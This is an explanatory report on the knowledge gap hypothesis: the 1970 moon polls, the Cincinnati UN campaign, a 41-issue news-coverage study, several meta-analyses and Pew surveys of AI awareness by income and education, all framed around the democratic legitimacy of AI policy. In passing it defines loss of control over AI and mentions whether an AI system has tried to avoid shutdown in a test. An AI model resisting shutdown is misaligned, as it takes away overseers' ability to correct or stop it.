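# Unequal public awareness of AI risk and the democratic legitimacy of AI policy

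## The knowledge gap hypothesis and the question of consent

In American surveys, people with high incomes and college degrees are more likely to say they have heard a lot about artificial intelligence (AI) than people with low incomes and less schooling, and men are more likely to say so than women. Meanwhile, governments are deciding how far to restrict AI, and people on opposite sides of that debate claim to have public support.

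Researchers use the term *knowledge gap* for a difference in what social groups know about a public matter, usually between people with more and less education. The idea is much older than public worry about AI, and one of its first examples concerned space flight. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, compared national polls from 1949 and 1965 that asked Americans whether people would reach the moon. In 1949, few people with either a college or a grade-school education believed it. By 1965, more than 80 percent of the college-educated did, against 38 percent of those with only a grade-school education. American newspapers had greatly expanded their science coverage between the two polls, and the gap had grown much wider even though both groups had learned something.

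If the same thing is happening with AI, more publicity about its dangers may widen the gap in public understanding. That would matter for democratic government because citizens would live under rules that only some of them had the means to judge.

### The dispute over AI risk

*AI risk* means possible serious harm from AI, including lost jobs, misuse by criminals or hostile states, and loss of human control. Control is lost when a capable system pursues goals its makers never intended and they cannot correct or stop it. *Extinction risk*, the possibility that AI kills all humans, is the most disputed kind. Those who take it seriously argue that companies are making systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that a mistake with a sufficiently capable system might be impossible to undo. Skeptics answer that getting from today's systems to extinction would require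 several steps nobody has shown to be likely, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Much of the disagreement is about whether methods of control will keep pace with capability, and how much evidence a society should demand before it acts against an irreversible harm.

The policy choices follow from those judgments. A government can require safety tests before a company releases a system, make developers pay for damage, limit the sale of advanced computer chips, or halt some kinds of development altogether. It can also leave the technology mostly alone and focus on retraining workers. Each option burdens different people. A halt would delay whatever medical or economic benefits AI brings, while a permissive policy puts workers at risk of losing their jobs and, if the pessimists are right, everyone at risk of something worse. A person who knows AI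 only as a tool that writes school essays will weigh these drawbacks differently from a person who has also heard the argument about control, though either may have the better judgment.

### The Cincinnati campaign

Organizers in Cincinnati, Ohio, ran into the problem in the late 1940s, when they spent six months trying to teach the whole city about the United Nations. Sylvia Eberhart reported, in a survey article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, that a third of Americans could not state the organization's purpose even in vague terms such as working for peace. Press and radio had by then covered it heavily for more than a year.

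*Report on an Educational Campaign* (Star and Hughes, 1950) describes surveys taken before and immediately after the Cincinnati effort. The first, by the National Opinion Research Center, showed that people already interested in the United Nations would welcome information even if they knew little, while well-informed people without that interest paid little attention to it. The researchers therefore advised the organizers to concentrate on arousing interest among the groups that most needed the information. The organizers then put out a large and inventive body of material, but the second survey showed that it had reached few people in those groups.

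According to a later summary by Tichenor and colleagues, the people the campaign did reach tended to be better educated, younger and male. Less educated and older people virtually ignored it, so it mainly reached those who needed it least.

Star and Hughes attributed their results to interest, concluding that information spreads only once ordinary people see that it affects them. Education could explain the results equally well, since the interested and the educated were largely the same people, and a single campaign in one city is not enough to separate the two effects. Researchers have debated the two explanations ever since.

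### The hypothesis and its five causes

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien thought Cincinnati was an example of a general pattern. Their *knowledge gap hypothesis* is that as the mass media carry more information about a subject, people of higher socioeconomic status learn it faster than people of lower status, so that the "gap in knowledge between these segments tends to increase rather than ..." *Socioeconomic status* is a person's standing by education, income and occupation. The three researchers used education alone as a measure of it, and most later researchers have done the same.

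Under the knowledge gap hypothesis, less educated people can still learn from the news, but they learn more slowly than more educated people. The hypothesis covers public affairs and science, which have some general appeal, but not topics with a special audience, such as sports, stock prices and lawn care. It also rests on two assumptions that later caused problems. The first is that people do not lose knowledge during the period under study. The second is that more coverage is still teaching people something, or at least that different groups may stop learning at different levels.

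They proposed five causes. More educated people have better *communication skills*, meaning they read and comprehend better. They also have more *stored information*, which helps them notice a topic in the news and understand it. Their *social contacts* are wider, so they have more conversations about public affairs. The fourth cause is *selective exposure, acceptance and retention*, the tendency to seek out, believe and remember some information and pass over the rest. Whether people look at news at all is closely related to their education, whatever their opinions. The fifth cause is *the media system itself*. In 1970 most news of science and public affairs appeared in print, which higher-status people used more and which editors tailored to their tastes. Newspapers also dropped a subject once it stopped being new, whereas advertisers repeated their messages until everyone knew them.

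These causes reinforce one another. A reader who understands the first article about a subject has more stored information when the second appears, and more to talk about in between. The hypothesis therefore predicts a widening gap, whereas a difference in reading ability alone might produce only a steady one.

### The evidence of 1970

The hypothesis can be tested in two ways. Over time, better-educated people should learn about a heavily publicized topic faster than less-educated people. At any given time, education and knowledge should be more strongly correlated for heavily publicized topics than for less publicized ones.

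The polls about the moon are the best-known test of the first form. The American Institute of Public Opinion, George Gallup's polling organization, asked four times between 1949 and 1965 about the prospect of reaching the moon. Belief that it would happen rose by more than 60 percentage points among college-educated people and by about 25 among people with a grade-school education. In polls about earth satellites and about the link between cigarettes and cancer, belief also became more closely correlated with education, though the correlation remained weak for smoking. Gaps also widened over much shorter periods. When Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in the Soviet Union in 1964, educated Americans heard the news sooner, and the difference between education groups grew over the next two days.

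The moon series has weaknesses, several of which Tichenor and colleagues pointed out. Nobody measured how much coverage respondents had seen. The college-educated group of 1965 contained more young people than the 1949 group. Pollsters asked about the next 50 years in 1954, but about the next 20 in the other surveys. More awkwardly, they were asking for a prediction. A well-informed person in 1949 could reasonably have doubted that anyone would reach the moon by 1969, so the researchers had to assume that people who believed it would happen were better informed.

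If news widens the knowledge gap, taking the news away should narrow it. A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed Merrill Samuelson to test this. He gave 11 questions on current events to people in a town whose papers had been on strike for a week, and to people in a nearby town whose paper was still publishing. College-educated people answered 1.08 more questions correctly than people with a high-school education in the town with a newspaper, but only 0.44 more in the strike town. Both groups scored lower in the strike town, the college group by almost a full question and the high-school group by about a third of a question. But the towns differed in size, industry and wealth, and Samuelson had no scores from before the strike, so the strike town may have had a small gap even before the strike.

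For a more direct test, interviewers in Minneapolis and St. Paul asked a sample of 600 people in April 1968 to read two newspaper science articles each and say what they remembered. The scientists and other sources quoted in the articles judged the accuracy of each remembered statement, and a reader's score was the number of statements they rated reasonably accurate. The researchers counted how often each topic had appeared on the front page in the previous year. They then calculated the correlation between education and understanding, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

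| Articles | More publicized topics | Less publicized topics |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and biology, read first | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Medicine and biology, read second | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Social science, read first | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Social science, read second | 0.28 | 0.12 |

All four comparisons run in the predicted direction, but none is strong. For articles read first, the researchers reported no significant difference between more and less publicized topics. For articles read second, they stressed that the correlation was significantly above zero only where publicity was high. That result is weaker than it looks, because the high-publicity and low-publicity correlations do not differ significantly in a standard test on the published figures. Even the largest correlation means that education accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in understanding.

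The 1970 paper established a pattern, mainly from polls about reaching the moon, but did not settle its cause. Tichenor and colleagues were pessimistic about closing the gap. They had little doubt that the landing of July 1969 had convinced nearly everybody that people could reach the moon, but they considered this an exception, because the media usually lose interest in a subject before less educated people have caught up. They had some hope for television, which people of all educational levels watched.

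### Conflict, interest and ceilings

The same three researchers, Donohue, Tichenor and Olien, published the first serious amendment in 1975, based on results from Minnesota communities that had been through local disputes. Interviewers asked people what they had heard about an issue, such as logging, river pollution or a plan for regional government, and judges counted the accurate statements in each answer (Jeffres, Atkin and Fu, 2011, *Knowledge and the Knowledge Gap*). Where an issue had stirred up the whole community, knowledge of it was more evenly spread. AURA Lab's *knowledge gap*, a reference page at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, attributes this to the broad attention that intense conflict attracts. People who would never read a long article about water quality hear about the river from neighbors who are angry about it. During a conflict, less educated people gain reasons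 to learn about an issue and people to discuss it with, which educated people ordinarily have more of.

The finding limits the original hypothesis in a way that matters for AI. People who live near a polluted river know what they stand to lose. Loss of control over a future AI system is remote and hard to picture, and in that respect it is more like earth satellites than a polluted river. Job losses at a local employer might be closer to the river case.

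In 1977 James Ettema and Gerald Kline questioned whether the gap showed any failing in the less informed. It could reflect a *deficit*, meaning that people with less education lack the skills or background to learn from the news. Or it could reflect a *difference*, meaning that they are able to learn but have less reason to, because the information is of little use in their lives. Ettema and Kline proposed that motivation, and the usefulness of the information to the person, decide who learns faster. If they are right, the gap should shrink when a subject matters equally to everyone, as it did in the Minnesota disputes, whereas a gap caused by a deficit should persist. The Cincinnati results also fit the difference explanation, since interest was a better predictor than prior knowledge of who would welcome information.

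One difficulty with the "difference" explanation is that people judge whether information is useful to them partly from what they already know. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, two critics of information campaigns, observed in 1947 that interest and learning grow together. A warehouse worker who has never heard that AI might change warehouse work has no reason to follow the news about it, so the lack of interest reflects the knowledge gap it was supposed to explain. Ettema and Kline's argument is strongest for information people have seen and ignored, and weaker for risks they have never heard of.

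Their other warning concerned *ceiling effects*, in which a gap shrinks only because the leading group can score no higher on the measure. If a survey asks whether people have heard of AI at all, and nearly every graduate already says yes, any further rise among other people narrows the gap, even if graduates have gone on to learn much more that the survey does not measure. The moon landing may be an example. It closed the gap on whether people could reach the moon, but that does not mean the public had become equally knowledgeable about space flight.

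### Measuring awareness

A study's findings therefore depend a good deal on the questions used. *Reported awareness* is what people say they have heard or know about AI. Pollsters like it because one question is enough, but two people who have heard "a lot" may mean very different things, and a confident person may claim more than a modest one who knows the same. *Tested knowledge* is the share of factual questions about AI that people answer correctly. *Unprompted awareness* means naming AI in answer to an open question that does not mention it, such as one about what threatens humanity. It is the most demanding of the three in one respect, because AI must already be on a person's mind, but people who know a lot about AI may still name something else.

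According to Jeffres and colleagues, the Minnesota researchers drew a similar distinction in 1973 between "knowledge of" a subject, meaning familiarity with it, and "knowledge about" it, meaning formal and analytic understanding. Reported awareness is closer to familiarity, and tested knowledge is closer to analytic understanding. A gap in one need not imply an equal gap in the other.

Jeffres and colleagues caution that researchers can mark answers right or wrong where experts have settled a matter, but where experts disagree or the evidence is thin, a "gap" may be a difference in belief. This applies with some force to AI risk. A survey can test whether people know which company makes a given chatbot, but the probability that AI will cause human extinction has no settled answer. If graduates give a higher or lower figure than other people, this does not show that either group knows more.

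This report uses two measures of a gap. A *percentage-point gap* is one group's percentage minus another's. An *odds ratio* is the odds of an answer in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the share who give the answer divided by the share who do not. A ratio of 1 means no gap. In the 1965 moon poll, the figures were about 80 percent for the college group and 38 percent for the grade-school group, a gap of about 42 points. The odds were 80/20 = 4 and 38/62 = 0.61, so the odds ratio was about 6.5. In 1949, the figures were roughly 20 and 13 percent, a gap of about 7 points and an odds ratio of about 1.7, so the gap widened by both measures.

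The percentage-point gap and the odds ratio can move in opposite directions. Suppose 60 percent of graduates and 40 percent of other people have heard of a risk, and after a year of news the figures are 95 and 85. The percentage-point gap has halved, from 20 to 10, but the odds ratio has risen from 2.25 to about 3.4 because very few graduates still haven't heard of the risk. The percentages are better for measuring how many people a campaign has not reached. The odds ratio is more useful for spotting a ceiling effect, since percentages near 100 have little room to differ. Researchers have tested the hypothesis more than a hundred times since 1970, with mixed results, partly because of choices of measure like these.

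### Legitimacy and consent

Even if the gap in awareness of AI risk is large and real, whether anything is wrong with the policies made in the meantime depends on what *legitimacy* means. In the normative sense, legitimacy is a government's right to impose a policy. In the sociological sense, it is people's acceptance of that right. Either can exist without the other. A government that controls the news may be widely accepted without deserving it, and a court may have every right to issue a ruling that most people reject. Surveys can measure acceptance, but establishing the right requires an argument about what governments owe the people they rule.

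Unequal awareness affects the two senses differently. It may not reduce acceptance at all, because people who have never heard of an AI rule are unlikely to object to it. A government could find that ignorance convenient, at least until something went wrong. But unequal awareness is a problem in the normative sense, because many theorists of democracy, including Robert Dahl, hold that citizens are owed a fair chance to understand the decisions that bind them.

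One of the oldest accounts of a government's right to rule is that it comes from the consent of the governed. Consent is an act that gives someone permission to do what they would otherwise have no right to do. It is easy to confuse with approval in a poll, which is an attitude. If a patient tells a friend that an operation sounds like a good idea, a surgeon may not operate because of that remark. The patient must agree to that specific operation, after hearing the main risks and while free to refuse.

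A poll on AI policy lacks most of those features. The respondents, perhaps a thousand of them, authorize nothing by answering, and people outside the sample were not asked. The pollster chooses the question and its wording, and respondents may be considering the subject for the first time. If 70 percent favor a rule, the other 30 percent still have not agreed to it. A poll can still be good evidence of what people want, and a government that ignores it may be governing badly.

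Requiring every citizen to understand every policy would also be too strict. Nobody could meet that standard for banking law or aircraft safety, and in a representative democracy people mostly authorize legislators to decide the particulars. But voters can hold legislators to account on AI only if they can tell when their own interests are at stake. Voters who have less chance to learn this have less control over AI policy than others.

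## Does more news widen the gap? A study of 41 political issues

Most researchers who tested the knowledge gap hypothesis after 1970 asked people how much news they read or watched instead of measuring the coverage itself. They then compared heavy users with light users. If education and knowledge were more closely correlated among the heavy users, the researchers concluded that news coverage had widened the gap.

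Heavy news users may know more for reasons other than the news. They may be richer or more interested in politics, and some people follow a subject because they already know a lot about it. People also misjudge how much news they consume, and their answers don't show whether the news contained the fact the pollster asked about. In *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment*, Jerit, Barabas and Bolsen (2006) got around these problems by counting news stories.

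They collected 41 national surveys that one American polling firm carried out between 1992 and 2003. Each survey included a factual question about a recent event, such as whether President Clinton's health plan guaranteed coverage to workers who lost their jobs. People could know these answers only from recent news, whereas they may remember from school how many votes it takes to overturn a veto.

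For each survey, the researchers counted the news stories from the previous six weeks that contained the correct answer. They measured total coverage using the Associated Press newswire, which nearly all American daily papers use. They also counted stories in *USA Today* and on the *CBS Evening News* to compare newspapers with television. The newswire count averaged ten stories per issue and ranged from 0 to 39.

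A count like this does not depend on anyone's memory, and a respondent's education cannot affect it. It is still not an experiment, because editors decide what to cover and may favor issues that educated people already care about. The researchers checked two likely sources of bias and found that neither partisan issues nor presidential initiatives received significantly more coverage than the rest.

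### The tobacco settlement

The study's clearest comparison comes from a single survey of 1,201 people in December 1998, shortly after the tobacco industry settled with the American states. The same people answered questions about three issues related to the settlement, so differences between respondents cannot explain the results. In the previous six weeks, the newswire had carried 28 stories about the billions of dollars the industry would pay, 11 about a ban on some advertising, and 4 about individuals' right to sue, which was not part of the settlement.

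Over 70 percent of respondents answered correctly about the payments and the advertising ban, but only 25 percent did so about the right to sue. The researchers then estimated the chance of a correct answer for two otherwise typical people, one with a high-school diploma and the other with some schooling after college. On the right to sue, both had a 23 percent chance. On the payments, the high-school graduate had a 65 percent chance and the other person had a 77 percent chance, a gap of 12 percentage points.

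Hardly anyone in either group had learned about the right to sue, so the absence of a gap on that issue was not a good sign. This is a floor effect, because no gap can open until somebody has learned something.

A 1997 survey about Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, gave less consistent results. Consistent with the hypothesis, education made no significant difference to knowledge of a proposal with no coverage or one with 11 stories, but it did make a difference for a plan to charge the wealthy more, which had 25. However, education mattered most for a proposal to cut payments to health care providers, which had only 12 stories. The difference between 11 and 12 stories cannot explain that, so something else about the topic or the question must have mattered too. With only 494 respondents, chance may also have affected the results.

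Across the 41 issues, the share of correct answers ranged from 4 percent, on a drug plan of President George W. Bush, to 90 percent, on how people catch West Nile virus. On the seven least covered issues, the most educated people led the least educated by an average of 2 percentage points, and on one of them, medical errors, the least educated did better. On the seven most covered issues, the average gap was 20 points. Among those seven, the gap was widest, at 33 points, on why stem cell research was controversial, and narrowest, at 7 points, on West Nile virus. The West Nile question concerned a threat to everyone and could be answered in one word, "mosquitoes."

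### The model

Some questions are harder than others, and the people in one survey differ from those in the next. To allow for this, the researchers used a *multilevel model*, which treats people and surveys as separate levels. Its first equation is about people:

Knowledgeᵢⱼ = β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼ · Educationᵢⱼ + … + εᵢⱼ

Here *i* is a person and *j* is the survey that person answered. β₀ⱼ is the general level of knowledge in the survey, and β₁ⱼ is the education effect, meaning how much better people do with each step up a seven-step scale of schooling. The dots stand for income, age, race, gender and how closely the person followed the issue, and ε covers whatever the model leaves out.

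In an ordinary regression, the education effect would be a single number. In this model it can be large in one survey and zero in another, and another equation accounts for the variation:

β₁ⱼ = γ₁₀ + γ₁₁ · Volumeⱼ + γ₁₂ · Difficultyⱼ + δ₁ⱼ

Volume is the number of stories, Difficulty is how hard the question was, and δ is the variation that neither explains. Under the knowledge gap hypothesis, γ₁₁ is above zero, meaning that education matters more when there is more news. A similar equation for β₀ⱼ tests whether more news raises the general level of knowledge, and in this study it did.

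The researchers estimated γ₁₁ at 0.002, which is small but significantly above zero. The education effect was 0.071 at the average level of coverage, about ten stories. It would be 0.071 − (10 × 0.002) = 0.051 with no stories and 0.071 + (29 × 0.002) = 0.129 with 39 stories, two and a half times the effect with none. These figures are coefficients in a *probit* model, which the researchers used because an answer is either right or wrong. The model converts the sum of its terms into a probability, so the coefficients themselves are not percentages. The table shows the resulting chances of a correct answer for a typical person at each level of education, with odds ratios calculated from those percentages.

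| Coverage in six weeks | High-school diploma | Schooling after college | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire, 0 stories | 22% | 29% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Newswire, 39 stories | 57% | 78% | 21 | 2.7 |
| Newspaper, 0 stories | 24% | 32% | 8 | 1.5 |
| Newspaper, 17 stories | 48% | 69% | 21 | 2.4 |
| Television, 0 stories | 25% | 36% | 11 | 1.7 |
| Television, 7 stories | 46% | 60% | 14 | 1.8 |

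Heavy newswire coverage tripled the percentage-point gap between more and less educated people and also raised the odds ratio, so the gap widened by either measure. Less educated people still became more than twice as likely to answer correctly, which the 1970 hypothesis allows.

Interest also mattered. Each step on a four-step scale of how closely people followed an issue counted for 0.270, nearly four times as much as a step of education. This fits what Star and Hughes found, though some people presumably followed an issue because they already knew about it.

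### Newspapers and television

Newspaper coverage widened the gap much more than television coverage did. As television coverage rose from no stories to the maximum of seven, high-school graduates gained 21 points and the most educated gained 24, and the odds ratio hardly changed. Jerit and colleagues thought the style of reporting might explain the difference between the two media. *USA Today* gave the background to an issue significantly more often than CBS did, and background is probably harder to follow for people with less schooling, whereas pictures make a television report easier to follow.

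The difference between newspapers and television is less certain than it looks in the table. Each newspaper story raised the education effect by 0.004 and each television story by 0.002, but the television estimate is so imprecise that the true figures could be equal. Seven television stories are also too few to show what would happen if an issue led the evening news for a month.

Television may now do less to narrow the gap than it did then. When there were only three to five channels, viewers at certain hours had to watch the news or switch off. Cable and the internet gave them entertainment at every hour, and an early study, *Efficient Choice, Inefficient Democracy?*, reported a wider gap between the best and least informed among people who had these new media than among people who had neither. Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026), in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions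 in 18 Countries*, cite research suggesting that people with less education are now especially likely to avoid the news. In their own survey, people who used traditional news media knew more about politics, particularly if they used the public broadcaster.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Hwang and Jeong's (2009) meta-analysis, *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis*, combined the results of 35 years of research and found an average correlation of 0.28 between education and knowledge. According to the blog post *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010), they used 71 results from 46 studies. The gap was no larger for heavily publicized issues than for others, and it did not grow over time. If that is right, publicity does not explain why educated people know more. Hwang and Jeong also found smaller gaps on health and science than on social and political topics, and smaller ones on local or personal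 issues than on international ones.

Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, analyzed studies published between 1966 and 2018 and came to the opposite conclusion, that more media information widened the divide between people with more and less education. Television kept the gap about the same, while print and especially online media appeared to increase it.

Part of the trouble is method. Cecilie Gaziano, who had also reviewed the field, criticized Hwang and Jeong's 2009 analysis. In *Response to "Notes on 'Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis'"* (2010), they wrote that her greatest concern seemed to be how they had tested the hypothesis. In any meta-analysis of publicity, studies of famous topics usually differ from studies of obscure ones in other ways too, such as the country and the difficulty of the questions. Those differences can hide an effect of publicity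 or produce a false one. Jerit and colleagues used one polling firm and one way of counting stories, and they adjusted for difficulty. Their study is better evidence on this point than either average.

The gap may also widen first and then close. *Dynamics of political information transmission* (Elenbaas, 2013) combined 59 surveys of 20,943 people in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom around the 2009 European elections, and measured how widely political facts had spread across each country's media. People strongly motivated to learn pulled ahead at first, but their lead disappeared once coverage became widespread. If education gaps behave the same way, a comparison of "high" with "low" publicity could show the gap either widening or narrowing, depending on where researchers draw the line between the two.

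Tichenor and colleagues suggested in 1970 that a gap might close if publicity stayed intense long enough. But Elenbaas studied motivation rather than education, and in the American data the most heavily covered issues still had an average gap of 20 points.

### Finding the news and learning from it

More coverage could widen the gap in two ways. Educated people may come across more of it (*selection*), or they may learn more from the same amount (*processing*). If selection is the main cause, showing the news to more people should help a good deal. If processing is the main cause, the news has to become easier to understand, or people need better skills.

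Boukes and Vliegenthart (2019), in *The Knowledge Gap Hypothesis Across Modality*, studied processing by surveying the same Dutch adults up to three times between February and June 2015. In the first round, 6,386 people reported how often they used particular news programs, newspapers and websites. Participants in later rounds answered questions about four facts that had only recently become news, such as which state-owned bank was in trouble over its directors' bonuses. News use was again self-reported, but people described their habits before the facts came out, so knowing the facts cannot have shaped the habits.

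People who made more use of newspapers, news websites or television news learned more. Less educated readers learned as much from newspapers and news websites as highly educated readers did, although the researchers had expected highly educated readers to learn more from newspapers. Less educated viewers learned very slightly more from television news than other viewers did, but this difference was no longer statistically significant at the usual level when the researchers repeated the analysis with a method better suited to their uneven data.

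The Dutch and American findings on newspapers can both be true, because Jerit and colleagues measured what newspapers printed, while Boukes and Vliegenthart measured what people learned from reading them. In the Dutch sample, educated people read newspapers somewhat more often, while less educated people watched more television news. When fewer of the less educated read newspapers, more newspaper coverage will widen the gap even if every reader learns equally from it.

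Records of what people read online support this account. *Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (Wirz, de León and colleagues, 2025) combined surveys with the browsing data of 403 people in Switzerland and 471 in Germany at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Less educated people visited less online news, both in general and about the virus. They also knew less about the virus's origin, though not about its severity. But they learned more than more educated people did from the COVID news they saw. The researchers concluded that the gap came mostly from what news people chose to read. COVID-19 was an unusual subject because it threatened everyone at once, and the browsing data left out television.

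Ulloa, Leonard and colleagues (2026), in *The Knowledge Gap in a High-Choice Media Environment*, tested in Germany whether people with less education need only a reason to look for information. They randomly assigned people to receive verbal encouragement, a financial incentive or neither. They asked the first two groups to search online for information about child support, the energy transition and cannabis legalization. Software recorded participants' browsing, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports.

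The encouragement led people at different levels of education to search about equally. But the gains in knowledge went mainly to people who had more education or already knew more about politics and government. An unplanned analysis suggested that these people were better at navigating search results. This counts against Ettema and Kline's "difference" explanation, because the less educated participants had a reason to learn and acted on it, but still learned less.

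The two German results are consistent if searching takes a skill that reading the news does not. A journalist has already picked out and explained what matters in an article, while someone using a search engine has to choose search terms, judge the results and work out which page answers the question. A small experiment with 123 South Koreans is consistent with this. Yang and Grabe's *Knowledge acquisition gaps* found that highly educated people understood the news equally well in a newspaper and online, while less educated people learned more from the newspaper.

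News can also prompt the people who are already best at finding information to look for more. In *Beyond Knowledge Gaps*, Niederdeppe studied five cases in which a national celebrity fell ill with cancer or died of it. Educated Americans were more likely than others to respond to the news by looking for information about the disease.

### The belief gap

On politically contested topics, education may stop predicting who gives the correct answer. Douglas Hindman, a communication researcher at Washington State University, calls the result a *belief gap*, a difference in beliefs about a factual matter that follows ideology or party more than education. *Climate Change and the Belief Gap Hypothesis* (Kyshia, 2013) summarizes his work with five national surveys from 2006 to 2008. Ideology predicted better than education whether Americans thought there was solid evidence of global warming. Hindman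 also expected ideology to become a stronger predictor over time, but the data only weakly supported that.

He found a sharper case in the American health care law of 2010. Republicans saw less value in it than Democrats, and the difference grew in the months before it passed. But according to Washington State University, party was also the best predictor of whether people knew what the law contained, and education was not a significant one. Some respondents may have answered out of party loyalty. Even so, a pollster who took their answers as a measure of knowledge would have found no education gap on one of the most heavily covered issues in the country. In three surveys, *The Knowledge Gap Versus the Belief Gap and Abstinence-Only Sex Education* (2015) likewise reported growing differences between liberals and conservatives but no widening gap by socioeconomic status. This fits Lind and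 Boomgaarden's meta-analysis, which found the link between education and knowledge only on uncontested topics.

Whether AI risk will follow the same pattern depends on which part of it researchers ask about. A belief gap concerns facts that people can check, such as whether an AI system has ever tried to avoid shutdown in a test or how many jobs an industry has lost. People can't check the probability of extinction in this way, so a split between Democrats and Republicans over it would be an ordinary political disagreement.

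Whether people divide by party over facts they can check depends largely on politicians. Hindman thought the news media had accurately reported the agendas of party leaders who wanted voters to see health care as a choice between parties, and he did not blame the media for the split. American politicians of both parties have called for restrictions on AI, and others in both parties have opposed them, so voters do not yet have an obvious party line to follow. AI risk does not yet look like a belief gap, but a single election campaign could change that. A warning sign would be if party began to predict correct answers better than education does, as happened with the health care law.

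### What this predicts for AI

As long as AI risk stays uncontested in this sense, the 41-issue study implies that the gap in tested knowledge will be smallest where there has been little news. If a few stories mention a rule that AI companies must report accidents, graduates and other people will probably be about equally unaware of it. If the rule then becomes a leading story, everyone should learn more, and graduates should learn the most. A gap of around 20 percentage points would match the American results from 1992 to 2003, although many of those issues concerned health, and the study covered only six weeks of news at a time. AI has been in the news for years, and nobody has shown how such long coverage affects an education gap.

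Simple, constantly repeated facts could be an exception, as they were with West Nile virus. Nearly everyone may come to know that AI can write an essay. The argument that people might lose control of AI has more steps and is harder to explain on television. In that respect it resembles the stem cell controversy, which had the widest gap of all.

The German search experiment suggests that a campaign telling people to look up AI risk would mostly benefit those who already know how to search. Clear explanations that people come across without looking should do more for everyone else. If the parties do take opposite sides, the education gap in correct survey answers might shrink without anyone becoming better informed.

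## Awareness of AI by income and education: the Pew surveys of 2022 to 2026

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, has asked adults five times since December 2022 how much they have heard or read about AI. The first survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the series covers the years in which AI became a regular subject in the news. The series spans more than three years, whereas the 41-issue study covered six weeks at a time, but it measures only how aware people say they are.

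*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that in February 2026, 48 percent of adults had heard a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022.

| Survey | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

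The share who had heard a lot grew by seven points from each survey to the next until June 2025. It then rose by one point in eight months, which is within the margin of error. Awareness may have leveled off, but the last increase is hard to interpret because Pew also changed the question in 2026. Pew dropped an introductory sentence saying that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do," such as recognizing speech or pictures. That explanation may have helped people who had come across AI without knowing the name for it, or it may have made people think of voice assistants instead of chatbots. The earlier 21 points of growth all came under the old wording.

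Pew recruits its panel by drawing addresses at random, and it weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on education, age and other characteristics. Because people refuse at each stage of recruitment, only 3 or 4 percent of those originally selected answer a given survey. A high-school graduate who agrees to join the panel may well follow the news more closely than one who refuses, and weighting cannot correct for that. If so, the real education gap in awareness is wider than the measured one.

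### Did the gap grow?

Pew's reports do not all break down awareness by both income and education. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) gives both for 2022. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), the table for June 2025 includes education but not income, while the 2026 awareness table includes income but not education. The income comparison therefore runs from 2022 to 2026, and the education comparison from 2022 to 2025.

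Pew defines middle-income people as those whose family income is between two-thirds of the median and double the median, after adjusting for household size and local prices. In the 2026 survey, this range was about $51,900 to $155,600 a year for a family of three. People below the range are lower-income and those above it are upper-income. Because the limits move with the median, inflation alone does not shift people from one group to another.

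In 2022, 37 percent of upper-income adults and 20 percent of lower-income adults had heard a lot about AI. In 2026, the figures were 60 and 44 percent. The income gap did not grow, whether measured in percentage points (17 in 2022 and 16 in 2026) or as an odds ratio (about 2.3 in 2022 and about 1.9 in 2026).

The same calculation for education and age gives less uniform results.

| Groups compared | Heard "a lot," 2022 | Heard "a lot," later | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
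|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower income (to 2026) | 37% and 20% | 60% and 44% | 17 → 16 | 2.3 → 1.9 |
| Postgraduate degree and high school or less (to 2025) | 37% and 19% | 60% and 38% | 18 → 22 | 2.5 → 2.4 |
| College degree only and high school or less (to 2025) | 30% and 19% | 55% and 38% | 11 → 17 | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| Ages 18–29 and 65 or older (to 2026) | 33% and 19% | 61% and 36% | 14 → 25 | 2.1 → 2.8 |

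The awareness gap between people with postgraduate degrees and people with a high-school diploma or less widened by four points, but the odds ratio hardly changed. When two groups rise from near the bottom of a scale toward the middle, the point gap widens even if the odds ratio stays the same, which is the reverse of a ceiling effect. With 38 percent of the less educated group having heard a lot about AI, an odds ratio unchanged from 2022 would have put the postgraduate figure between 60 and 61 percent, and the actual figure was 60. The four extra points are about what the general rise in awareness would produce by itself, although someone who wants to know how many more people are being left out could fairly call that a wider gap.

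On both measures, people whose highest qualification was a college degree pulled further ahead of those with a high-school diploma or less. This is the best evidence in the series for a widening gap, but it is not very strong. In 2022, the margins of error were 2.4 points for the college group and 3.0 points for the high-school group, so the margin for the gap between them was nearly 4 points. If the 2025 gap was about as uncertain, chance could produce a change of five or six points, about the size of the six-point change observed.

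By the same reasoning, the surveys could easily have missed a small change in the income gap, and the fall in the odds ratio from 2.3 to 1.9 may also be chance. The new wording adds some doubt. If the old explanation mainly helped people who knew little about AI, dropping it would have lowered the figure for lower-income adults and made the 2026 gap look too wide. If it mainly helped the better informed, the gap would look too narrow. But the surveys could detect a large change, since they showed the gap between the youngest and oldest adults growing from 14 to 25 points.

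The gaps by income and education appear to have stayed about the same size, while the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by 19 to 25 points in every income and education group. Lower-income adults gained 24 points, compared with 20 for middle-income adults and 23 for upper-income adults, so they almost caught up with the middle group. In 2026, the main income gap was between upper-income adults and everyone else.

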